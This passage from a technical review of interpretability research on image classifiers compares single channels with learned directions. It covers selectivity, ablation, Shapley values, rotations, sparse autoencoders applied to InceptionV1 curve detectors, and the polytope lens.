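Bau and colleagues also found that the channels important to the most classes matched their labels best. Channels important to one class or none were harder to interpret. This makes sense if the clearest channels detect things such as snow or trees, which help identify several kinds of scene.

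### Training networks to be less selective

Ablation can show only what happens when a trained network loses a unit that it has learned to use. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, wanted to know whether a network needs to learn selective units in the first place. They added selectivity to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × mean class selectivity

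A positive α rewards selectivity and a negative one penalises it. They left out the output layer, whose units have to be selective.

| Network and images | Mean selectivity | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.22 | rose from 51.6% to 53.6% |
| ResNet18, Tiny ImageNet | from 0.35 to 0.12 | no significant change |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 2.5 times lower | none |
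| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | about 20 times lower | fell by about 2 points |
| VGG16-like network, CIFAR-10 | 10 times lower | fell by about 1 point |

Increasing selectivity was harmful. Even the smallest increase they tried significantly lowered ResNet18's accuracy, and a large one reduced it to about 25%.

The penalty could in principle shift selectivity from single channels to combinations of channels instead of removing it. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective combinations and found that their selectivity had fallen too, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed.

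The experiment shows that networks can classify images well with units that are much less selective. Ordinary networks may still use the selective units they have. A VGG-16 network might have learned to recognise ski resorts without a snow channel, but the one Bau and colleagues studied had such a channel, and it performed worse when they removed it.

Networks may have more selectivity than they need because it helps them early in training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity in early and intermediate layers rises sharply during the first few passes through the training images, then falls. Removing selective units from these layers did much more damage during that early phase than later. The paper describes the remaining selective units as a vestige of that early phase.

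### When is a unit an object detector?

Researchers have also disagreed about which units are selective. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures to the same units of AlexNet, using about 720,000 photographs that the network classified correctly. In one fully connected layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 units they tested had a class selectivity above 0.9.

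A unit can reach this level of selectivity while missing most images of its class. Suppose it has an activation of 10 for one in ten butterflies and one in 200 other images, and 0 for the rest. Its mean activation is 1 for butterflies and 0.05 for other images, which gives a selectivity of about 0.9.

Unit 1199 in an earlier fully connected layer is a real example. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies. The unit qualified as a butterfly detector under an earlier definition, which required only 75% of these images to show the same thing. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarch photographs, and 72 of the other monarch photographs didn't activate the unit at all.

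Lowering the threshold for a response includes more butterflies but also more of everything else. To find the best compromise, Gale and colleagues used a measure called informedness:

informedness = share of the class above the threshold + share of other images below it − 1

The unit's highest informedness was 0.82, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. But more than 99% of the images that activated the unit above the threshold for that score were not monarchs.

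As with the huskies, much of this false-alarm rate comes from the rarity of the class. The unit couldn't identify monarchs on its own, but its output could still be useful to later layers, which can combine it with the outputs of other units.

Gale and colleagues also examined three units that Network Dissection had ranked as the best bus detectors in versions of InceptionV1 and VGG-16. None met the 75% standard, and one scored zero. This comparison is somewhat unfair to Network Dissection, which assesses bus detection pixel by pixel. A photograph labelled as another class can still contain a bus, and a unit's response to that bus would count as a false alarm if judged only by the class label.

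They concluded that these networks don't learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They acknowledged that this depends partly on what "detector" means, and that unit 1199 responds to some feature more common in monarchs than in other classes. They considered this consistent with Zhou and colleagues' ablations.

### Features that serve many classes

Class selectivity is a particularly poor measure for channels like 3b:379. InceptionV1 learns to recognise classes such as dog breeds, which *Curve Detectors* points out are many levels of abstraction away from curves. Curves appear in photographs of clocks, cups, wheels and many other things. If the channel's mean activation were 12 for clocks and 8 for all other classes, its selectivity would be only 0.2, however reliably it detected curves.

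Leavitt and Morcos describe a 2018 experiment by Ukita that measured selectivity for a feature, orientation, rather than for a class. Removing highly selective units harmed classification more than removing less selective ones. Networks with more orientation-selective units also tended to do better on new images. The findings about class selectivity therefore don't necessarily apply to edge or curve detectors.

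Evidence that a channel detects a feature is not evidence that the feature matters to the classifier. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) use single-neuron methods as a case study of relying too much on intuition. They want researchers to turn their intuitions into hypotheses that an experiment could refute. For a curve channel, one such hypothesis might be that removing it weakens circle detectors more than straight-edge detectors, and lowers accuracy most for classes of round objects.

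### Channels that can replace each other

Redundancy between channels makes the results of such experiments harder to interpret. Suppose two channels both detect wheels, and a network recognises 80% of cars with one or both of them but only 50% with neither. Removing either one alone has no effect, so each seems useless, but removing both lowers accuracy on cars by 30 percentage points.

Shapley values, from game theory, address this by averaging the improvement each unit brings over every possible order of adding the units. In the example, each wheel channel comes first in half of the orders and adds 30 points. In the other half it comes second and adds nothing, so both channels get a value of 15.

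Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, applied this method to Inception-v3. An exact calculation would take far too long, so they estimated the values by sampling and concentrated on finding the highest ones. Removing the 30 filters with the highest values effectively destroyed the network's accuracy on ImageNet. A small group of filters can therefore be essential to the network, even though removing a single filter usually makes little difference. These filters may not be very selective, since a filter that helps with every class can get a high value.

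### Measuring effects instead of activity

An analyst can estimate how much each channel raises or lowers the class score instead of testing every possible set of channels. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (Melander, Alaoui and colleagues, 2026) used Integrated Gradients to estimate each channel's contribution to the highest class score in ResNet-50 on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Integrated Gradients averages gradients over several steps between a baseline and the actual input.

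A very active channel can have a negative contribution, which counts against the class in the photograph. On any one photograph, contributions were also concentrated in fewer channels than activations were.

Melander and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to find groups of channels that tend to contribute together, and selected the most closely associated group for each of the 1,000 classes. They then removed either the group's most heavily weighted channels or all the others. Removing 2% of the channels, chosen from the two groups most closely associated with black widow spiders, greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected.

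Across all the classes, groups based on contributions worked better than groups based on activations, and fewer channels had to be removed to eliminate a class. The researchers found and tested the groups on photographs from the same set, which may have made both methods look better than they are, but comparing them is still informative. The method became much more effective between the sixth and seventh of the network blocks tested. The researchers suggest this may reflect a change in how the network represents meaning.

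*Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers* (2026) selects channels by location. The method reconstructs an image from each channel and ranks the channels by how much of the image's energy falls within a chosen region, such as the tail of a Birman cat. Removing channels from the highest-ranked down affected the classification of Birman cats more than removing them in the reverse order or at random. The ranking came from one photograph but also worked on the other test photographs of Birmans, which suggests that it isn't specific to one image. The experiment covers only one breed.

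An intervention can also start from a damaged image and restore selected units. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) did this in a network that reconstructs images. Restoring only the 36 neurons that respond selectively to speckle, a grainy kind of noise, did not improve the reconstruction. The task is different from classification, but the neurons' responses to speckle again poorly predicted which neurons had to change to improve the output.

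## Comparing channels with other directions in the same layer

Researchers have compared channels with random directions and with directions found by a search. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found that removing a random direction from a layer of AlexNet harmed the worst-affected class less than removing a channel. Channels therefore seem to be better units than arbitrary mixtures of channels. But random directions are a weak baseline, and InceptionV1 spreads its car feature over several dog detectors, which suggests that some mixtures are more meaningful than any channel in them.

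### What a rotation loses

Take a layer with only two channels, one for fur and one for wheels. Rotating its axes by 45 degrees gives two new directions:

first = 0.71 × fur + 0.71 × wheel

second = 0.71 × wheel − 0.71 × fur

| Photograph | Fur | Wheel | First | Second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur only | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | −7.1 |
| Wheel only | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Half as much of each | 5 | 5 | 7.1 | 0 |

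The rotation loses no information, because rotating back recovers the original numbers. If we also rotate the next layer's weights, the classifier gives the same answers. But the new directions are much harder to describe. The first has the same value for all three photographs, and the second depends on both fur and wheels.

In a network without ReLUs, the choice between these pairs of axes would be arbitrary. The ReLU makes it matter because it acts on each channel separately. If it acted on the rotated directions instead, it would turn the −7.1 for fur into 0. The fur photograph would then give (7.1, 0), the same as the photograph with half as much of each, so later layers would respond to both in the same way.

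When a channel tracks only fur, the ReLU can remove weak or negative evidence of fur without affecting evidence of wheels. This favours aligning features with channels during training, although the benefits of superposition may outweigh this effect.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved a related result about pairs of networks. They assume that, in two consecutive layers, a linear map plus a constant converts one network's pre-ReLU values into the other's. They also assume that both networks use the channels in question, meaning that each channel's pre-ReLU value crosses zero on some inputs and its output has a non-zero weight into the next layer. Under these conditions, each used channel in one network matches a distinct channel in the other, except for scale.

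The proof relies on the kink in the ReLU, where its slope changes from 0 to 1. A linear map that preserves all the information can't remove a kink. Each network's kinks occur where one of its own channels crosses zero, so the two networks' kinks can coincide only if their channels do. If one network's axes were at 45 degrees to the other's, the kinks would be in different places and the next layers would no longer match.

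If a task needs at least m used channels in a layer of d channels, at least m/d of the channels must match. For example, if a task needs at least 360 of 480 channels, at least 75% must match. Yamins and Nayebi also proved a version for networks that match only approximately. The result doesn't imply that each channel has one meaning, because two networks could match channel for channel and each have a channel that responds both to cat faces and to car fronts.

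### Random directions, judged by eye and by labels

The best-known evidence against treating channels as special directions predates most of the work on InceptionV1. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, picked single units and random directions in a layer, found the images with the highest value for each, and looked for something those images had in common. They used a small network for handwritten digits and then AlexNet.

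The random directions seemed as meaningful as the units. For the digits, the images that most activated one unit shared a diagonal stroke, and those that most activated one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. The researchers concluded that the units were no better than a random set of axes for inspecting what a layer represents. They acknowledged that this kind of analysis doesn't explain responses to other inputs.

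Bau and colleagues tested the same idea with Network Dissection in 2017. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, then counted how many different concepts the new directions matched. They matched 80% fewer than the original channels. Partial rotations caused a smaller drop, which grew with the size of the rotation. As in the example with fur and wheels, a suitably adjusted network could use the rotated layer to classify images exactly as before, so the clarity of the channels is a separate property from the information in the layer.

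The results of the two studies differ partly because they used different ranges of activation. If fur activations reach 30 in the best photographs but wheel activations reach only 20, the first rotated direction has values of about 21 for fur and 14 for wheels. Its top photographs will all show fur, so it will look like a fur detector even though it also responds to wheels. Network Dissection uses the strongest 0.5% of positions across the whole dataset, which are more likely to include wheels and so reduce the overlap with fur.

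Szegedy and colleagues counted a direction as meaningful if its images visibly shared any property, while Bau and colleagues required a match with a label in Broden. Some rotated directions may have detected things that Broden has no label for. The 80% drop also depends on a cut-off, since a direction whose overlap falls from 0.05 to 0.03 no longer counts as a detector. Even so, the rotation test is better evidence than the judgement by eye, because it applied one fixed rule to every direction in the layer.

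### Shared axes in networks and brains

If a layer's axes were arbitrary, separately trained networks would be unlikely to share them. Testing whether they do requires a measure that is sensitive to rotation but not to the order of the channels, since channel 12 in one network may correspond to channel 300 in another. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) presents such a measure, which matches units by their responses. It has to match every unit, even one with no real counterpart. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (2026) presents a version that can leave some units unmatched.

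In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found that axes were consistent between individual brains and between artificial networks with different designs and training goals. Brains also shared axes with networks trained on the same kind of sensory input. The researchers report that these axes have practical advantages, such as needing fewer active neurons.

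*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the axes help with classification by training 180 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. Some training runs rewarded a layer for matching the axes of a reference network, and others penalised it for doing so. For every layer tested, the networks rewarded for matching were significantly more accurate, and the gap was wider for deeper layers.

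This fits the idea that the ReLU makes some axes more useful than others. But the matching measure also depends on what information the layer contains, so the penalty may have discouraged useful features as well as useful axes. A stricter test would hold the information fixed and change only the axes.

### Fitting a direction to a concept

Channels can be better than random directions and still be worse than well-chosen ones. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, looked for the best direction for each concept in Broden. To outline a concept in an image, they gave every channel in a layer a weight and combined the channels like this:

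prediction = σ(the sum, over all channels, of weight × (1 if the channel exceeds its threshold, otherwise 0))

A position counts as showing the concept if the prediction is above 0.5, which happens when the sum is positive. For cars, the weights might be 2 for a wheel channel, 1 for a window channel and −3 for a fur channel. A position with wheels and windows gets a sum of 3 and counts as part of a car, while one with wheels and fur gets −1 and doesn't.

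Fong and Vedaldi fitted the weights on one set of images and tested them on another. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best single channel for 75.7% of concepts, compared with 91.6% in the first layer. Even for simple colours, combinations could score up to four times as high as the best single channel. Most of the concepts for which the combination did worse were very small objects or had few training examples.

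In the last convolutional layer, which has 256 channels, performance at outlining concepts in images peaked at 8 channels for materials and parts of objects, 16 for whole objects and 128 for colours. Performance at deciding whether an image contained a concept was best with about 50 channels for most kinds of concept.

Combinations also worked on less obvious examples. The best single channel for dogs often missed dogs completely because its activation stayed below the threshold, whereas the combination usually gave a sensible outline even for images near the bottom of its range.

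These results show that information about a concept is usually spread over several channels, but the channels may still be good units. A direction for cars could add a wheel detector to a window detector, each with one clear meaning. The Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles on interpretability, calls this kind of distributed representation "composition" and distinguishes it from superposition. It also mentions a trivial kind, where a representation that isn't distributed has been rotated, as in the example with fur and wheels.

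The fitted weights give some support to studying channels individually. By AlexNet's third layer, the correlation between a channel's own score for a concept and its weight in the combination was significant for about 80% of concepts. Knowing which single channels detect dogs therefore tells an analyst something about the dog direction.

### Directions found without labels

Directions for labelled concepts can't reveal anything that nobody thought to label. Klindt and colleagues therefore used k-means, which needs no labels, to group activations from an early layer of a ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10. They used each cluster centre as a direction. By their automatic score, based on the similarity of the top five images, these directions were clearer than single channels and directions from several other methods, including a simple sparse autoencoder.

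Klindt and colleagues then divided the channels into a clearer half and a less clear half and ran k-means on each. The directions it found in the two halves scored about equally well, so even channels that were hard to interpret contained information about clear features.

Part of this advantage comes from k-means itself, which groups images with similar activations, and in an early layer such images tend to look alike. The improvement was largest with average colour as the measure of similarity and smaller with more abstract measures.

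People also find learned directions easier to recognise. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, recruited 481 people for a version of the two-photograph test. For each of 80 units in a network, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and factorised the whole layer's activations for those photographs into ten directions with no negative weights. They tested the direction that was strongest in the most photographs.

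In two of the three experiments, the weakly activating reference images came from the same or related ImageNet classes as the strongly activating ones, which made it harder to answer by elimination.

| Experiment | Single units | Learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original test | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, related classes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, related classes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The scores for learned directions rose with depth in both networks, while the scores for single units showed no significant trend. The learned directions also affected the class scores at least as much as the units did, so they were not clearer just because they were irrelevant to the classifier.

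The comparison favours learned directions in one respect, because each was the most common of ten candidates while the unit had no alternatives. If the unit were 4e:55, the chosen direction might capture only cat faces. Participants would then do better but learn nothing about the unit's response to cars. Colin and colleagues also found that their attempt to prevent elimination only partly succeeded.

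To measure how closely a direction lines up with a single channel, they used this formula for a layer with p channels:

alignment = (√p − sum of weights / length of direction) / (√p − 1)

The score is 1 for a single channel and 0 for an equal mixture of all channels. The directions averaged 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 256 channels, a direction spread equally over 100 of them would also score 0.40, so these directions are far from single channels.

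Colin and colleagues interpret the lower score as a sign that ResNet50 has more superposition. But factorisation also groups channels that are active together, as in the earlier example with fur and snout. Only ten directions are used to describe a layer, so each one has to cover many channels whether or not those channels share features.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder learns many more directions than the layer has channels, but uses only a few of them to describe any one position. It first converts the layer's activations into feature values:

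value of feature i = max(0, encoder weights of i × activations + bias of i)

It then adds up the corresponding directions to reconstruct the activations:

reconstruction = constant + the sum, over all features, of value × direction

Training adjusts the weights, biases and directions to minimise a loss:

loss = (distance between activations and reconstruction)² + λ × the sum, over all features, of value × length of direction

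The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second discourages the use of many features at once. A larger λ strengthens this penalty. The second term includes the length of each direction because training could otherwise shrink the penalty by making the values tiny and the directions very long.

The earlier car example shows why this can separate shared features. A car raised both a poodle channel and a husky channel to 8. An autoencoder could represent these activations as 8 of a poodle direction, (1, 0), plus 8 of a husky direction, (0, 1). With λ at 0.1, the penalty is 1.6. A car direction of (0.71, 0.71) with a value of 11.3 gives the same activations for a penalty of 1.13. If cars are common enough, this lower penalty favours learning the car direction.

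However, the same penalty can produce a wrong description. For a photograph with a poodle and a husky at the same place, the activations are (10, 10), and the car direction again has a lower penalty than the two dog directions. The penalty also makes all values slightly too low. Reducing the car's value by 0.05 lowers the penalty by 0.005 and raises the squared error by only 0.0025, so a perfect reconstruction doesn't minimise the loss.

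### Extra curve detectors in InceptionV1

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1's first five layers. Gorton trained them on activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring positions where the layer was strongly active. The autoencoders learned two to eight times as many features as inputs. In mixed3b, Gorton used only the five-by-five branch, which contains all the known curve detectors.

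Gorton tested the learned features with drawn curves of many orientations and radii, as the OpenAI researchers had done for 3b:379. Some features closely matched the existing curve channels. Others filled several gaps in the family by responding most strongly at orientations for which it had no channel.

Such a feature doesn't necessarily correspond to a separate detector in the network. If a curve at one channel's preferred orientation gives (100, 10) on two neighbouring channels, and a curve halfway between their preferred orientations gives (70, 70), an equal mixture of the channels gives 78 for the first curve and 99 for the second. The mixture therefore responds most strongly to the halfway curve, even if the network never uses that mixture. To show that the network uses it, an analyst could check whether later channels, such as circle detectors, depend on the mixture in the appropriate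 place.

The results for channels with two preferred curves are stronger evidence of superposition. One of these channels separated mainly into three features. Two each responded to a curve at a single orientation, and the third still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with a larger λ. As λ increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and those of the single-curve features rose, as expected if the double-curve feature was an artefact.

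The autoencoder also separated other channels into clearer parts. Channel 3b:376 responds to object boundaries, most strongly those with fur on one side. The autoencoder found one feature for boundaries in general and another for fur boundaries at the same orientation. Channel 44 of conv2d1, which was uncategorised in the 2020 catalogue, separated into features for brightness gradients, colour contrasts and edges.

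Gorton describes the work as a very early report and gives examples but does not measure how common such improvements are. Bozoukov has since extended the approach to later layers. The DUNE study's results for ConvNeXt V2 suggest that it also helps in a newer convolutional network.

### The costs of learned directions

The most obvious drawback is that the reconstruction is incomplete. This reduced ConvNeXt V2's accuracy very little, but even a small average error may hide the omission of a rare feature, because leaving out something that appears in a few photographs hardly changes the loss.

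Retraining the autoencoder can also change the directions, as it did in the repeated runs on DINOv2. Barez and colleagues list this instability as a known problem, along with duplicate and "dead" features. A feature that an analyst has named may be missing from the next run, whereas channel 3b:379 stays the same.

It is also unclear how to choose between autoencoders. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared common quality measures with a new automatic test for vision models:

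1. A captioning model describes each patch of an image.
2. A language model reads the captions and activations for five images that strongly activate a feature, and writes an explanation of the feature.
3. A language model uses the explanation to predict the activations for patches of ten other images, of which five strongly activate the feature and five are random.
4. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

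Established measures, such as reconstruction accuracy and the number of active features, did not correlate with this score or with each other. So an autoencoder with a lower loss may not have clearer features. The study covered vision transformers, and its mixture of strongly activating and random images can inflate the scores of overly general explanations. Even so, it gives little reason to trust any one of these measures on a convolutional network.

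Directions that look clear may also reflect the photographs rather than what the network has learned. Klindt and colleagues discuss testing this with untrained models. Random filters can respond to colour, as the untrained ResNet-50 units did, so grouping their activations can produce sets of similar images. A useful control is to train the same autoencoder on an untrained copy of the network and check whether the resulting features are less clear.

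### Regions instead of directions

A more radical objection is that no set of directions can fully describe a network with ReLUs. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), Black, Sharkey and colleagues point out that a direction can have different effects at different strengths. Let t be the value of a direction that feeds two later channels:

channel A = max(0, t − 2)

channel B = max(0, 2t − 10)

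At t = 4, the channels give (2, 0), so only A is active. At t = 10, they give (8, 10), so B is stronger. If a direction had one fixed meaning and t measured only its intensity, later layers should not switch from one feature to another as t increases. In one experiment, scaling up a hidden layer's activations for a photograph of a cougar made the network classify it as a cheetah.

Black and colleagues propose studying regions of a layer's activation space called polytopes. Within a polytope, each later channel is either always on or always off, so the network from that layer onwards acts as a single linear function plus a constant. Crossing a boundary between polytopes switches at least one of these channels on or off. A spline code identifies each polytope by listing a one for each channel that is on and a zero for each that is off. In the example, the code is (1, 0) at t = 4 and (1, 1)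 at t = 10.

A real network has too many polytopes to study individually, but neighbouring ones usually transform their inputs in similar ways. Black and colleagues therefore suggest that a feature may be a group of nearby polytopes. They tested several consequences of this idea on InceptionV1.

Most clusters of activations had one meaning, such as a particular kind of animal in mixed4c. Clustering the spline codes also grouped similar images, although the codes record only which channels are on. Most of the directions found by factorising the activations had one meaning too. These results support looking beyond single channels, but they don't show that regions are better than directions.

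The researchers then measured how densely boundaries lie between two images:

boundary density = number of differences between the spline codes / distance between the activations

If the codes differ in 30 places and the distance is 60, the density is 0.5. Boundaries were denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. The difference was small but significant, and more robust in higher layers. This fits the idea that the network places boundaries where they are needed to separate meanings.

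The test of scaling was less successful. Black and colleagues expected dense boundaries wherever stronger or weaker activations changed the predicted class. They found a dense shell of boundaries close to the origin, which activations crossed as they became weaker. But as activations became stronger, the predicted class often changed where there were few boundaries. So at best, the boundaries show how weak an activation can become before its meaning changes, but not how strong it can become.

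Regions are also difficult to combine into an explanation. Clustering assigns each position to one group, so a dog on grass and a dog on snow might need separate groups. Two sets of directions could instead describe the dog and the background independently. Black and colleagues said they were not sure that the benefits of polytopes outweighed this difficulty.

### Reasons to keep studying channels

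The boundaries between polytopes lie where individual channels switch on or off, so studying these regions still depends on the channel axes. The objection to directions is therefore also a reason to pay attention to channels.

Channels need no additional training, have no reconstruction error and are the same for every analyst. They are also the units that the network's weights connect. An analyst can use these weights to calculate how a learned direction affects a later channel. If the lorry channel has weights of 0.5 from the poodle channel and 0.3 from the husky channel, its weight from the car direction is 0.71 × 0.5 + 0.71 × 0.3, or about 0.57. A car value of 11.3 then contributes 6.4, the same as the poodle and husky channels together contribute when each has an activation of 8.

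Tracing the car feature backwards is harder because its value comes from the autoencoder's weights, bias and ReLU, which are not part of the classifier. The analyst has to explain those as well as the channels that feed them. For 3b:379, the incoming weights already show how smaller curves combine into a larger one, so a learned direction would have to reveal something more to justify this extra work. It is more likely to be justified for 4e:55, whose incoming weights mix cats with cars.
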